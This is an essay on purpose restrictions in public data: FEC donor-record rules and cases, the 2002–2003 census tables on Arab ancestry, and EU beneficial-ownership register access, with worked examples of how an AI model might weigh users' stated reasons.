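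The federal appeals court for New York reversed that decision. Judge George Pratt (1991), in *Federal Election Commission v. Political Contributions Data, Inc.*, reasoned that Congress wanted to make political contributions public while protecting donors from salesmen. He therefore read "commercial purposes" to cover only uses that could bring donors unwanted solicitations, such as for cars or credit cards. PCD's reports informed the public and were of little use to salesmen. Only two of its more than 100 customers said they had bought reports for solicitation, and neither ended up soliciting anyone.

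Legi-Tech, a California company owned by a newspaper group, was a less sympathetic defendant. It sold online access to a database of donors that at first included street addresses and telephone numbers. It had also copied the Republican committee's invented donors into the database. In its internal plans, the company predicted a government lawsuit and welcomed the publicity. At least 51 customers bought access, and Legi-Tech knew that some of them, including the Teamsters union, used the database to find people to ask for money. Another subscriber, the International Funding Institute (IFI), turned the data into a mailing list called "Active Republican Donors". According to the FEC, a broker rented the list to about five customers, and a court later ordered an $18,000 penalty in a separate case.

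In *Federal Election Commission v. Legi-Tech, Inc* (1997), Judge Joyce Hens Green fined the company $20,000 for four violations. She accepted the FEC's view that donor information may appear incidentally in a publication but may not be the main thing on sale. She pointed out that PCD had omitted addresses and apparently did not know of any customers who used its data for solicitation. She also rejected Pratt's reasoning because he had in effect deleted "or for commercial purposes" from the statute.

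Green also argued from purpose, but she counted more purposes than Pratt did. She reasoned that committees spend heavily on finding donors, and that if anyone could copy their lists, they would have less reason to look, raise less money and pay for less political speech. She valued donors' privacy mainly because people who expect to be pestered may stop giving. The committees' investment does not come up in the passages of Senate debate that the two judges quote. But the salting clause fits the purpose of protecting that investment well, since it leaves committees to catch the copying themselves.

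Pratt's reading serves Buckley's first aim better, because it lets a small company sell research into who funds whom, but Green's is closer to the words of the statute. The two judges disagreed even though they had the same statute and the same debate to work from, so an assistant should not be very confident about a purpose it has inferred from a law.

### Scores, AI tools and a commission without a quorum

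In 2021 the company Tally Up asked the FEC whether it could use donation records to score lists of voters. It would have combined the donations of people on a list with those of similar voters who were not on it. *AO 2021-05*, the FEC's advisory opinion, ruled this out. The FEC had already said that people may not use donor names even to verify names on a commercial list. A tool can therefore break the rule without showing anyone a donor's record, if the record helps decide whom to ask for money. An AI model that ranked fundraising prospects by their past donations would do much the same thing.

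In another case that year, *AO 2021-02*, the FEC repeated its view that aggregated data, and data without donors' contact details, do not raise the privacy concerns behind the rule. The two opinions are compatible if what matters is how the totals are used. Attaching a score to a named voter may expose that person to sales calls, while publishing how much a group of donors gave does not expose anyone to them.

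The FEC has been unable to develop this guidance since it lost its quorum in spring 2025. It needs four commissioners to issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement actions, and it has two. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reports a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them approaching the five-year time limit. A Senate committee advanced two nominees on 1 December 2026, and their confirmation would restore the quorum. Until then, a company cannot get an official opinion on whether its AI fundraising tool is legal. The agency's staff still publish reminders. In the FEC's *Use of contributor information* (2025), they tell campaign treasurers that the rule exists to protect donors' privacy, but do not mention the committees' investment in their lists.

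### What compelled disclosure owes to donors

Unlike New York's payroll, which anyone may reuse without restriction, donor records come with conditions on their use, and the law requires donors to appear in them. This supports an argument about fairness. The state justifies forcing donors to identify themselves by the needs of elections and by promising to bar solicitation and commercial use. Someone who ignores those terms exploits the forced disclosure for a purpose the state never used to justify it. On this argument, that wrongs the donor even if the only result is a letter they throw away.

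The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, relied on a legal version of this argument in IFI's case in 1992. As Green quotes it, the court held that the defendants had "no claim of right to the benefit of the compelled disclosure" beyond what the restriction allowed. The court drew on Seattle Times v. Rhinehart, a Supreme Court case about a newspaper that obtained information through compelled disclosure for one purpose and faced a ban on using it for others. Because the restriction came attached to the disclosure, the D.C. Circuit applied at most intermediate First Amendment scrutiny, which requires a restriction to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and go no further than necessary. The court reasoned that IFI had no right to the data, which doesn't settle whether IFI wronged the donors.

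The main reply is that the statute contains the only promises made to people named in a public record. Congress banned two uses and could have banned more. Legi-Tech cited Supreme Court decisions, including Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn (1975) and Florida Star v. B.J.F. (1989), that protected publishers of truthful information from government records. Green admitted that those cases might have helped the company if personal privacy had been the only interest at stake.

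A recent case strengthens the reply. Tony McDonald, the lawyer for a county Republican party in Texas, gave $50 to a federal candidate in 2023. He kept the gift below $200 partly because he thought it would stay anonymous, but it went through an online platform, which reported it. In *McDonald v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), the Fifth Circuit held that disclosure alone, without some further harm, was not an injury he could sue over. In April he asked the full court to rehear the case, and the FEC's summary still gives the dismissal as the result.

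The reply is right about what the law promises, but the law promises less than Bellmon's speech suggests. A committee may sell, rent or trade its own donor list, so donors may get the letters anyway. Few donors can have considered the terms if a party's own lawyer misunderstood them. However, the reply shows only that a use the statute allows doesn't break a promise to donors. Such a use can still be harmful. The Fifth Circuit contrasted McDonald with members of the NAACP, a civil rights group, in Alabama in the 1950s, who had lost jobs and faced threats after people learned their names.

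### The Proposition 8 maps

In 2009 a website mapped donors to Proposition 8, the ballot measure that had banned same-sex marriage in California the year before. The map made it easy to find people who had supported an unpopular cause, which exposed them to harassment. But people can publish such a map without soliciting money or charging for it.

The federal rule almost certainly did not apply, since it covers reports filed with the FEC and this was a state measure. Even if it had applied, it would not have helped the donors, because publishing the map for free is neither solicitation nor commerce. If the makers had used FEC records and charged five dollars for the map, that would probably have been illegal under Green's reading, although the donors would have been no worse off.

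The map did not break the spirit of the rule. Bellmon told the Senate that the rule's only purpose was to stop commercial use, and when he spoke of sparing donors "all kinds of harassment", he meant sales pitches. The law deals with threats separately, by keeping some donors off the record. Under Buckley, a group can win an exemption by showing a "reasonable probability" that disclosure would bring its donors threats, harassment or reprisals. The FEC has granted exemptions through advisory opinions to only one organisation, the Socialist Workers Party. In ProtectMarriage.com v. Bowen (2011), a court refused an exemption to supporters of Proposition 8 because it found their evidence of harassment insufficient. The federal rule does not protect donors without an exemption from a harasser who isn't seeking money or customers.

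*Statement of Commissioner Dara Lindenbaum* (FEC, May 2024) describes how dangerous this gap can be. Finding a donor's address from their name once meant a trip to the FEC's office, but now takes fewer than half a dozen clicks. An abuser with no interest in politics could search for the parents of a woman who has left him and find the house where she is hiding. Lindenbaum wants Congress to stop the FEC from publishing street names and numbers, while committees continue to report full addresses to it. This would hardly affect Buckley's three aims, because the FEC needs the address to tell donors apart but voters don't. California and Texas already keep street addresses out of their online records.

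The FEC's own, narrower proposal of December 2024 would let donors who could show a reasonable probability of threats ask the agency to redact their address, occupation or employer. The Campaign Legal Center objected in *CLC Files Comment on Federal Election Commission Rulemaking* (2025) that the act contains no such exemption. The Institute for Free Speech, in its *Comments to the FEC on the Modification and Redaction of Contributor Information*, called the proposal too narrow because it left names public. The FEC lacks a quorum, so it cannot adopt the proposal. Maine instead restricts what people do with the data. Under the Maine Legislature's *Restrictions on commercial use of contributor information*, anyone who obtains donor information from the state's campaign reports may not make the mailing addresses public, a rule that would cover a free map of donors' homes.

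### A reporter, a fundraiser and an angry neighbour

Suppose a reporter asks an assistant which executives of a defence contractor gave money to members of Congress before the company won a contract. Pratt used almost this example to show what newspapers must be free to print, and Green agreed that they could print it. Reporting the donations also serves Buckley's first two aims. The assistant should help, and should warn the reporter to confirm each name in case it is one of the invented ones. It cannot verify that the user is a reporter, but that hardly matters here because the rule depends on how people use the information. The rule's wording and purpose would lead to different answers only if the reporter wanted to print the executives' home addresses. The rule lets a newspaper do that, but voters would learn nothing about the contract from the addresses.

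A fundraiser for a hospital asks the assistant to list local people who gave more than $1,000 to any candidate and to write a letter inviting them to donate. The rule forbids this regardless of the cause. The argument from compelled disclosure is strongest here because the use breaks an express condition, so it supports refusing even though one more charity appeal does little damage. The assistant can decline and suggest that the hospital rent a list from a committee willing to share its own.

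The fundraiser might instead upload a list of the hospital's existing supporters and ask which of them have made large political donations, so that the hospital can ask those people for more. After the Tally Up opinion, this looks like a forbidden use, and the assistant should say so, even though the request adds no new names and seems to be common practice. The Helen Brown Group, a fundraising research consultancy, says on its blog that every wealth-screening company in its sector added political giving to its product.

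The angry neighbour has fallen out with the woman next door over a campaign sign. He wants to know what she gave and where she works, and he wants help posting this, along with her address, to a local group. He isn't raising money or selling anything, so the FEC's written rule permits all of it. Buckley's aims give little reason to help, because voters learn almost nothing about who is behind a candidate from a private citizen's $50 donation. She could lose her job over the post or have strangers come to her door, and fear of that could discourage other people from donating. An assistant could reasonably tell him what she gave, which he could find for himself in a minute, and refuse to write the post. It should give the risk of harassment as its reason, because saying that the FEC's rule forbids the post would misstate the law.

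The woman next door might instead be a property developer who gave $50,000 to a group backing the local congressman. Her neighbour may be just as angry, but disclosure is meant to allow public scrutiny of a donation like hers and its connection to her business. The assistant should help him write a post about both and leave out her home address.

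## Official statistics: the US census tables on Arab ancestry

Campaign donor records name people, and some uses of them are forbidden. The US Census Bureau, by contrast, collects information from every household, keeps the individual answers confidential, and publishes group-level tables that anyone may download. In 2002 and 2003, Bureau staff compiled two such tables, on people of Arab ancestry, for the US customs authorities. The tables named nobody, and the Bureau said the figures were already on its website, but the episode caused so much anger that the Bureau changed its rules.

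### What counts as a statistical purpose

The U.S. Code's *Title 44* (2018) defines a statistical purpose as "the description, estimation, or analysis of the characteristics of groups" without identifying the people or organisations in them. The sixth of the United Nations Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics requires agencies to keep individual data strictly confidential and use them only for statistical purposes. US census law, as quoted in *Disclosure Avoidance Techniques Used for the 1960 Through 2010 Decennial Censuses* (2019), similarly bars the Census Bureau from using people's answers for anything but statistics, publishing anything that identifies a person, or letting outsiders see the forms.

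These rules protect the answers but do not limit what a reader does with a finished table. The definition in Title 44 also covers only what someone does with the data, not why. A table that police use to choose which neighbourhoods to search fits the wording, because it describes a group and identifies nobody.

The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2017) takes the narrower view that a statistical agency does not use its data for regulation or law enforcement. Wood's *The (Real and Imagined) Bounds of Statistical Purpose* (2026) calls statistical purpose a special case of purpose limitation and finds that organisations make different assumptions about what it covers.

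Earlier promises to the public went beyond confidentiality. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) recounts that President Taft proclaimed before the 1910 census that nobody could "be harmed in any way" by answering. During the First World War, officials reasoned that a proclamation was not law and used individual answers to that census to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. In 1929 Congress put a version of the promise into the census statute, which barred any use of the information to the detriment of the person it described.

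### The request

The first table, from August 2002, went to the Customs Service. It listed places with at least 10,000 residents and at least 1,000 people of Arab ancestry, and gave each place's total population and the number and percentage of people of Arab ancestry. The second, from December 2003, went to the agency's successor, Customs and Border Protection, by then part of the new Department of Homeland Security. It ran to more than a thousand pages and counted people by ZIP code (the US postal code), sorting them into Egyptian, Iraqi, Jordanian, Lebanese, Moroccan, Palestinian, Syrian and two general categories. Both tables drew on the long form of the 2000 census, which went to only one household in six according to the Migration Policy Institute, so the counts for small areas were rough estimates.

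The Bureau's director, Louis Kincannon, later explained how this came about, according to *Providing census tabulations to government security agencies in the United States* (El-Badry and Swanson, 2007). He said a junior official at Homeland Security could not get the figures from American FactFinder, the Bureau's public website for building tables, and asked a junior census employee for help. The employee then produced the figures.

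In April 2004 the Bureau analyst who had sent the second table emailed the customs official to say that superiors were asking how the agency had used it. The official replied the same day that the agency would use the figures to help choose the languages for airport signs about declaring currency. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained the emails and tables in July 2004 through a freedom of information request and published them in *Freedom of Information Documents on the Census*. *The New York Times* reported the story.

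Hermann Habermann, the Bureau's deputy director, defended the tables as standard practice. According to Taipei Times' *US Arabs express concern over use of census figures* (2004), he said the Bureau had to give information to other federal agencies and had no authority to choose which agency got what, but did worry about how people would use the information.

### Did the reason fit the data?

Arab American groups did not believe the explanation about signs. In a joint statement published by the American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee (ADC), they pointed out that an airport sign does not depend on where people live or whether their families came from Syria or Egypt. In any case, 98% of Arab Americans were fluent in English. El-Badry and Swanson ask why the agency wanted figures for cities without an airport. Signs at an international airport also serve many travellers who live abroad,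 whom a census of US residents does not count.

The poor fit does not prove a hidden motive, since an official who could not work FactFinder may also have had little idea of which figures the job required. Robert Bonner, the customs commissioner, told the ADC that he was "mortified" and that his agency had never used, shared or kept the data. According to Clemetson's *Coalition Seeks Action on Shared Data on Arab-Americans*, he also said the agency had sought similar data on other ethnic groups. EPIC saw no sign of such requests. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer thought the explanation about signs "patently absurd". They wrote that Homeland Security had used the second table to target Arab Americans "for some unknown purpose", which contradicts Bonner's statement that his agency never used the data.

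An AI assistant could make the same comparison between a stated reason and the data requested. If an official asked for Arab ancestry by ZIP code to plan airport signs, the assistant could say that figures on passengers' languages would work better and offer to look for some. That would help an official who really was planning signs, while giving less to work with to one who was lying. The assistant can't make this comparison when the user gives no reason, and most people who ask for a table don't give one.

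### What the Bureau changed

The Bureau announced new rules within weeks. American City & County's *Census Bureau Adopts Policy On Sensitive Data Release* distinguishes special tabulations from extracts. A special tabulation is a new table that staff can make only from the confidential answers, while an extract rearranges figures the Bureau has already released. News reports called the Arab ancestry tables special tabulations, but they were extracts if Kincannon was right that the data were public.

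Under the new rules, a senior official had to approve any special tabulation on a "sensitive population" for a law enforcement or intelligence agency. The term covered children, non-citizens, prisoners, small minority groups and several others. Staff would send people who wanted extracts to the website and help them use it. If that was impractical, staff could make the extract themselves, but they had to ask who wanted it and get senior approval for sensitive requests. El-Badry and Swanson write that the Bureau would "no longer assist" such agencies with tables on sensitive groups, but this overstates the rule, which only required approval. In March 2005 the Bureau also appointed its first chief privacy officer, as an advisory committee had recommended.

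These rules weaken Habermann's claim that the Bureau had no choice, because an official who must approve a request can presumably refuse it. Trewin (2006), a former head of Australia's statistics office, agreed that agencies have some discretion over what they release.

The rules also left the published figures online for everyone, including the police, and restricted only the Bureau's own help. An AI assistant is much like the junior census employee, since it builds tables for people who can't use the website themselves. Samia El-Badry, who represented Arab Americans on the advisory committee, wrote to the Bureau that it did "not matter that Homeland security could have gotten the data on its own". The Bureau had told people like her that it would respect its principles, and she had repeated this to her community.

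That complaint applies less well to an assistant, because the company behind it made no promise to the people who filled in the census and doesn't need them to fill in the next one. If the assistant has a reason to refuse, it has to be the harm that a use may cause to the group or to the census.

### Names and neighbourhoods in the Second World War

Critics of the tables repeatedly cited the events of 1942, when the US government forced Japanese Americans out of their homes on the West Coast and interned more than 120,000 people. The Census Bureau helped in two different ways.

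At first the Census Bureau supplied tables. Census law still protected individual answers, but the Bureau could count people of "Japanese race" by city block and pass on the totals. Kenneth Prewitt, who ran the Bureau from 1998 to 2001, explains in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that these totals revealed nobody's identity but showed which blocks to go to. The totals complied with the ban on identifying people, but they are harder to reconcile with the 1929 promise about detriment.

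The Bureau's wartime director, J.C. Capt, wanted to go further. In January 1942 he told an advisory committee that if the defence authorities wanted names, he would give them "further means of checking individuals". He lobbied for a change in the law, and in March 1942 the Second War Powers Act suspended census confidentiality, which was restored in 1947.

Seltzer and Anderson found Commerce Department records showing that the Bureau had handed over names, which it had long denied. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* describes how, on 4 August 1943, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau requested the names and locations of Japanese Americans in the Washington area, and the Bureau complied. The Secret Service was investigating threats against President Roosevelt, and the Los Angeles Times (2007) adds that the man reported to have made one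 was already in a mental hospital.

Releasing names was the more serious breach of confidentiality, and nothing comparable happened in 2002 or 2003. But the tables without names contributed to a far greater wrong, the removals. The Army might have managed these without the tables, but the tables' use still shows that a rule against identifying people does not prevent serious harm to the group they belong to.

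### Harm to groups

Anderson and Seltzer therefore divide data into three kinds. Macro data are totals for a country or another large area. Micro data are individual records. Between them are meso data, tables for areas so small that someone can use them to find and target a vulnerable group. Confidentiality law treats meso data like any other total, although Anderson and Seltzer found that small-area tables had often played a part in serious human rights abuses. (AI agents that can re-identify people make meso data riskier still.)

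In *Statistics in the National Interest*, Prewitt agrees with Habermann that harm to a group cannot be a test for releasing statistics, and he leaves repairing that harm to politicians. Social policy is always about groups, and nearly every policy disadvantages some of them. A bureau that withheld any figure that might hurt a group would publish less and less, and policy would be worse informed.

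Anderson and Seltzer accept this for ordinary policy, such as formulas for distributing money. They think targeting is different because it turns a statistical system into a means of surveillance. They admit that "targeting" is hard to define, but note that "urban" and "employed" are too, and statisticians count both. A clinic that uses ZIP codes to decide where to hire Arabic speakers is also targeting a group, so using location can't be wrong in itself. Anderson and Seltzer make a better point about suspicion. The clinic needs only the group's average to be right, but a security agency that watches a neighbourhood because of its residents' ancestry treats that average as evidence against each of them, which the table cannot support.

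Prewitt still thought the Bureau should have refused the request, because of what he calls mission harm. The Bureau depends on people's cooperation, so it should avoid anything likely to reduce it, even if the public's fears are exaggerated. This test is more practical than asking officials to predict harm to groups, but it protects people unevenly, because a group that is too small or too frightened to protest does little damage to response rates. It also gives a bureau a motive to hide a doubtful release, though the events of 2004 suggest that hiding one is risky. And people who dislike a true finding could threaten to boycott the next survey unless the Bureau suppressed it.

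### Does misuse lower response?

Prewitt's argument depends on misuse making people less willing to answer, and there is less evidence for this than one might expect. El-Badry and Swanson describe a cycle in which controversy causes distrust, which lowers response rates. The Bureau then has to make more statistical adjustments, which lead to lawsuits and further controversy. They predicted that the American Community Survey, which was replacing the long form, would be affected first. But they give no response rates from before and after the news of July 2004, and they ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the question. One could compare response rates in areas with many Arab American residents with those in similar areas elsewhere, before and after the story broke.

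El-Badry and Swanson also cite the Netherlands, where public distrust led the government to postpone the 1981 census indefinitely. The country held its last conventional census in 1971, and for 2001 it had to combine surveys with administrative records. Distrust can evidently stop a census, but they do not say that misuse of data caused the Dutch distrust.

The best evidence comes from the 2000 census. As people were returning their forms, talk show hosts attacked the long form as intrusive, and some cited the internment. George W. Bush, then running for president, said he wasn't sure he would fill it in. Prewitt, who was the Bureau's director, feared that fewer people would return their forms, and he apologised for the Bureau's role in the internment in 1942, against the advice of senior staff. He says that later research, including a book he co-wrote, confirmed that the outcry affected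 returns.

This shows that bad publicity can lower response, though it doesn't isolate the effect of misuse, since most of the complaints were about the questions. It also suggests that misuse can do damage long afterwards, because the events of 1942 were still useful to the census's critics 58 years later. But El-Badry and Swanson cite 2002 research that found many people already doubted that the Bureau kept their answers confidential. The Arab ancestry tables may have confirmed their suspicions without changing their behavior.

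So the argument from trust is plausible for a scandal that reaches the news, but it gives an assistant little reason to refuse one user a table if nobody will hear about the request. The company behind the assistant has more reason to care if a security agency becomes a regular customer for such tables, since that could well become a scandal.

### Immigration enforcement and administrative records

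Anderson and Seltzer (2009) distinguish statistical data from administrative data, which an agency collects about identified people in order to tax them, pay them or run a service. Since 2025 there have been disputes over whether immigration officers may use administrative data from tax files and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. These files can give an officer a particular person's address, which no published census table can do. An assistant shouldn't refuse a question about published statistics just because of disputes over tax records. However, the public may not distinguish between the two kinds of data, and someone who hears that one agency has shared addresses may decide not to answer another agency's survey.

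In a separate dispute over published statistics, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, issued an order on 4 June 2026 limiting the methods the Bureau may use to protect privacy in its published data. On 4 August the Bureau delayed the release of American Community Survey data indefinitely. The Census Project's *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data* (2026) attributes the delay to the order. Restricting how the Bureau protects individuals' privacy can therefore reduce the group statistics available to the public.

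### What a statistical purpose licenses and restricts

The purpose of official statistics is a strong reason for an assistant to help with almost any question about groups, including whether people of one ancestry earn less than people of another or rely more on public benefits. Members of the group may dislike the answer, but they need the same figures to prove discrimination. A good answer would also give the margin of error, which can be large for a single ZIP code.

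The statistics are published to describe groups, so their purpose gives the assistant no reason to help a user single somebody out. For example, a table might show eleven people of Syrian ancestry in a small area, and a user might ask the assistant to find their houses by matching surnames in the voter roll. The purpose gives no reason to help even when the motive is kind. A church that wants to welcome new neighbours could put up a poster instead of looking for their houses.

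Enforcement is the hardest case. An immigration officer might ask for ZIP codes ranked by the share of residents born in Venezuela, to decide where to send patrols. A reporter might ask for the same table to check whether patrols have been following national origin. Both requests fit the legal definition of a statistical purpose. The assistant can reasonably give either of them the published figures and decline to plan patrols around them, because that would mean treating people's birthplace as grounds for suspicion. Withholding the table from everyone would probably hurt the reporter more, since a federal agency has its own analysts. But the customs official who could not use FactFinder also had a federal agency's resources, so even a powerful agency may depend on someone else's help.

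## European company ownership registers: access for those with a stated interest

The US Census Bureau sent the customs official the Arab ancestry figures before asking what they were for. By contrast, EU law now requires most people to show why they want to know who owns a company before they can get that information from an ownership register.

A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately controls a company or stands to profit from it, as the reporting network OCCRP explains in *The EU Ruling on Ownership Transparency and What It Means for Journalists* (2023). This may not be the person whose name is on the shares. Someone with a stake of at least 25% normally counts as a beneficial owner. The register lists the owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence, and the nature and size of the stake.

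An EU directive of 2015 required every member state to set up a register of company owners. Members of the public could use it only if they had a "legitimate interest", which the directive did not define, and governments interpreted the phrase very differently. In 2018 the EU dropped the condition and opened the registers to everyone. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down public access in *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), but its judgment quotes the legislators' reasons for granting it, which are clearer than those most publishers give. Reporters and campaigners would be able to scrutinise owners, people would know whom they were dealing with, and criminals would find it harder to hide money behind companies. The legislators called greater confidence in financial markets "a positive side effect and not the purpose".

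### The judgment of November 2022

A man known as WM, the beneficial owner of a real estate company, brought the first case, C-37/20, and the Luxembourg company Sovim brought the second, C-601/20. WM's company had asked the register to hide his details from the public. His job often took him to unstable countries with high crime, and the company argued that publicity exposed him and his family to kidnapping and extortion. Sovim had made a similar request, arguing that public access to its owner's details breached the owner's right to privacy. The body that runs the register refused both requests, and a Luxembourg court referred the two cases to the Court of Justice. The Court decided them on Sovim's broader argument and did not rule on how much danger WM had to show.

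Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, legislators may limit the right to privacy if they do so by law, leave its essence intact and pursue an aim of general interest. The measure must also be appropriate, necessary and proportionate. A measure does not count as necessary if a less intrusive one would achieve the aim equally well.

According to Zigo (2023), in *CJEU*, the Court considered the interference serious because the entries help build a profile of someone's wealth and investments. An unlimited number of people could read them, including people with reasons unrelated to money laundering, and could keep and pass on what they found. The Court accepted that public access helped fight money laundering, and that this aim could justify even a serious interference.

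The judges did not accept transparency as a sufficient aim in itself. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had relied on the EU treaties' principle of transparency, but that principle mainly concerns what public bodies do, and the registers mostly expose private people. New York's payroll is different because it shows the public how its own government spends money.

Public access then failed the test of necessity. The European Commission said it had been hard to define a legitimate interest. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), the judges replied that this was no reason to let everyone in. They thought that reporters and campaign groups working against money laundering had a legitimate interest, as did people about to do business with a company. The EU could therefore keep the scrutiny it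 wanted without opening the registers to everyone else. The judges also did not think the gains from full openness made up for the greater intrusion, since fighting money laundering is mainly a job for the authorities and banks.

The Court's adviser, Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella, had considered the interference moderate. He proposed a milder restriction, under which basic entries would stay public but users would have to register so that owners could, where necessary, find out who had looked. His approach relies on people behaving better when they can be identified, and doesn't require anyone to judge their motives.

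The argument that open registers are unnecessary depends on whether access based on legitimate interest works. Open Ownership's *Striking a balance* describes the access rules that followed the 2015 directive as ineffective, because many reporters and campaigners could not get the data or could not use it properly. The Court compared open registers with the way legitimate-interest access was supposed to work.

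The Court of Justice of the European Union has since extended its reasoning in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), issued on 3 September 2026. Latvia had published every shareholder of its public limited companies, with personal identification numbers and contact addresses, and let unidentified users download all of this data. Seventeen minority shareholders objected, and the Court found that EU law does not allow the practice. It said that disclosing minority shareholders did not appear to serve "any useful purpose" in protecting people who deal with a company, and it treated the anonymous bulk downloads as a further point against Latvia.

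### Who may look now

Directive (EU) 2024/1640, in the final text from the Council of the European Union, restores the condition of legitimate interest and defines it. The interest must be in preventing or combating money laundering, the crimes behind it, or terrorist financing. Several groups count as having one, including:

- journalists, campaign groups and academics whose work is connected with these crimes;
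- people likely to enter into a transaction with a company who want to be sure it has no link to them;
- foreign firms that have to check their customers under their own countries' laws;
- companies that sell customer checks to banks, other regulated firms and the authorities.

Anyone else can apply case by case. The register verifies the applicant's identity and occupation. Most applicants must also show a connection with the particular company, but journalists and campaign groups do not, because their work often starts before they know which company matters. Since 10 November 2026 registers have had 12 working days to reply, though they can extend this when requests surge. Successful applicants get a certificate valid for three years. If an owner asks who has viewed their information, the register may say that a journalist did, but not which one.

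The register can refuse an application, or withdraw access later, if it has "a reasonable concern" that the applicant will use the information for something else. The law here uses purpose to restrict access, and it goes further than the US rules on campaign donors, which forbid only two uses. A tenant who wants to know who owns the company that won't mend her heating has a decent reason to ask, but the directive doesn't recognise it. If she were about to sign a new lease and said she was worried about money laundering, she might get access. So even when a register checks documents, applicants have a reason to describe their purpose in terms the directive recognises.

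Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put these access rules into national law. On 25 September the Commission sent formal notices to 18 of the 27 for not declaring that they had finished. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*, checked what each of the 18 had done by 25 November, the deadline for replies. Austria had new rules in force, and Greece had passed a law but not yet started its access route. Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament. He found no new step in eleven of the countries. Some countries that received notices, such as France and Luxembourg, already let some applicants in. According to Teige (2026), in *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership*, anyone could still search Estonia's register by a person's name or a company's.

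### What investigators lost

At least eight countries suspended public access straight after the ruling, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). The anti-corruption group argues that companies use public systems and so belong to public life. It also calls the fear of kidnapping overstated, because registers don't disclose a person's net worth and owners can usually give a work address. This is true of a single entry, but somebody who knows that a man owns 60% of a company can look up its accounts and estimate what his share is worth, and an AI assistant can repeat this for every company he owns.

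The best evidence for open registers is what people found in them. Transparency International EU recounts that in 2018 its Czech branch used Slovakia's register to show that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company. cynews.cc's *Pro-secrecy ruling opens floodgates to dark money* describes how OCCRP had tried to confirm rumours about the hidden wealth of Lebanon's central bank governor. Luxembourg's register showed that he owned three companies with almost $100 million of property in Germany, Belgium and the UK, most of which the authorities later froze. Public access also let outsiders check the registers' accuracy. The Tax Justice Network's *EU court returns EU to dark ages of dirty money* reports that in 2020 journalists found that nearly a third of the companies on Luxembourg's register listed fictitious owners.

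These cases show that open registers were useful, but reporters and campaigners did the investigating in all of them, and the Court said such people should keep their access. How much was lost by closing the registers therefore depends on how well the replacement works for them. The groups give examples of past discoveries but don't count the investigations that closure stopped, which would be hard to do because nobody keeps a list of the stories reporters gave up on. Access was also patchy before the ruling, as VSquare's *Luxemburg Business Register case* points out.

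The obstacles are better documented. In 2025 Transparency International requested access to registers in 14 countries that admitted people with a legitimate interest, and published the results in *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*. Sweden granted access at once, and France and Austria took about 20 days. Germany had not answered a request made in March. Hungary took four months, then asked for proof of close links to the company and refused. Ireland refused because the request did not link the company to a convicted person or to assets in a high-risk country. An Irish reporter would have had to know of a conviction or such assets before seeing a record that might have led to either. The new directive should end this for journalists, but the test shows that officials who can check credentials sometimes reject people whose credentials are good.

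### A claim that a chatbot cannot check

A general-purpose chatbot usually has only the user's word for who they are. It can ask for a photo of a press card, but it has little way to check that the photo is genuine or that the card belongs to the user. If a register finds that someone lied, it can revoke a certificate tied to their verified identity, whereas a banned chatbot user can often open another account. Some assistants are better placed, such as one that a newspaper provides for its staff, because the newspaper already knows who they are.

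Verifying someone's occupation reveals little about their aim. In *Access to BO-Registers under new EU rules* (2024), the law firm Mishcon de Reya warned EU officials about Pablo González, a Spanish journalist whom Poland arrested on suspicion of spying and later released in a prisoner swap with Russia. A check on his occupation would have confirmed only that he was a journalist. This one case is a poor reason to distrust the press in general.

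When a user states an aim, an assistant can believe the user, ignore the claim and answer as it would for anyone, or weigh the claim by how much harm would follow if it were false.

The last of these can be written as a calculation. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, B the benefit of helping if it is, and H the harm of helping if it isn't. Helping is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, or when p is greater than H/(B + H). If B and H are equal, the claim only has to be more likely true than false. If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, the assistant has to be more than 99% sure, and a claim typed into a chat rarely justifies that much confidence. B and H should count only the benefit and harm beyond what the user could easily bring about without the assistant.

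Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and p changes with the policy. If people learn that claiming to be a journalist gets answers, more of them will lie about it and the claim will become weaker evidence. The assistant can still check whether the request fits the stated aim, as it could have with the airport signs, but a careful liar will write a request that fits.

### One request, three answers

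A user writes that he is a freelance journalist investigating money laundering through property in Tallinn. He names a developer and asks for a list of every Estonian company the developer owns, an estimate of what those stakes are worth, and the dates and hotels of the developer's next trips abroad.

An assistant that believes him tries to provide all three. This helps an honest reporter, and it resembles the directive's rule that journalists need not show a link to a particular company. But the register applies that rule only after checking who the applicant is, and it doesn't contain travel plans. A kidnapper would only have to type one sentence to the assistant to get the kind of information WM feared could be misused.

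If the assistant ignores the claim, it has to decide what to tell any stranger. It would refuse to trace the trips but would list the companies, because anyone can search Estonia's register by name. The wealth estimate is harder, since a cautious default would withhold a private person's wealth from everyone, including a reporter investigating how a man with a small declared income came to own an apartment block. The advantage of ignoring claims is that users can't gain by lying or lose out by explaining themselves honestly.

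The assistant should rely less on the user's claim the more harm a false claim could do, so each part of the request gets a different answer. Listing the companies requires almost no trust, because a liar could find the list himself in a few minutes. The estimate requires some trust, but the request fits the stated story, and reporters on money laundering often look into sudden wealth. The assistant can therefore work out rough values from the companies' published accounts and explain how uncertain they are. It should refuse to trace the trips, because doing so for a liar could get someone kidnapped, while a real reporter would gain little. A reporter who wants to question the developer can write to his company, and the assistant could draft the letter.

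If the developer's companies were in Austria, the assistant could not look them up itself. It could help the user apply to the register and later read the extracts he received. The extracts would be some evidence that officials had checked the user's occupation, though he might have got them from someone else. They would make the assistant more willing to estimate the developer's wealth, but it should still refuse to look for the developer's hotel.

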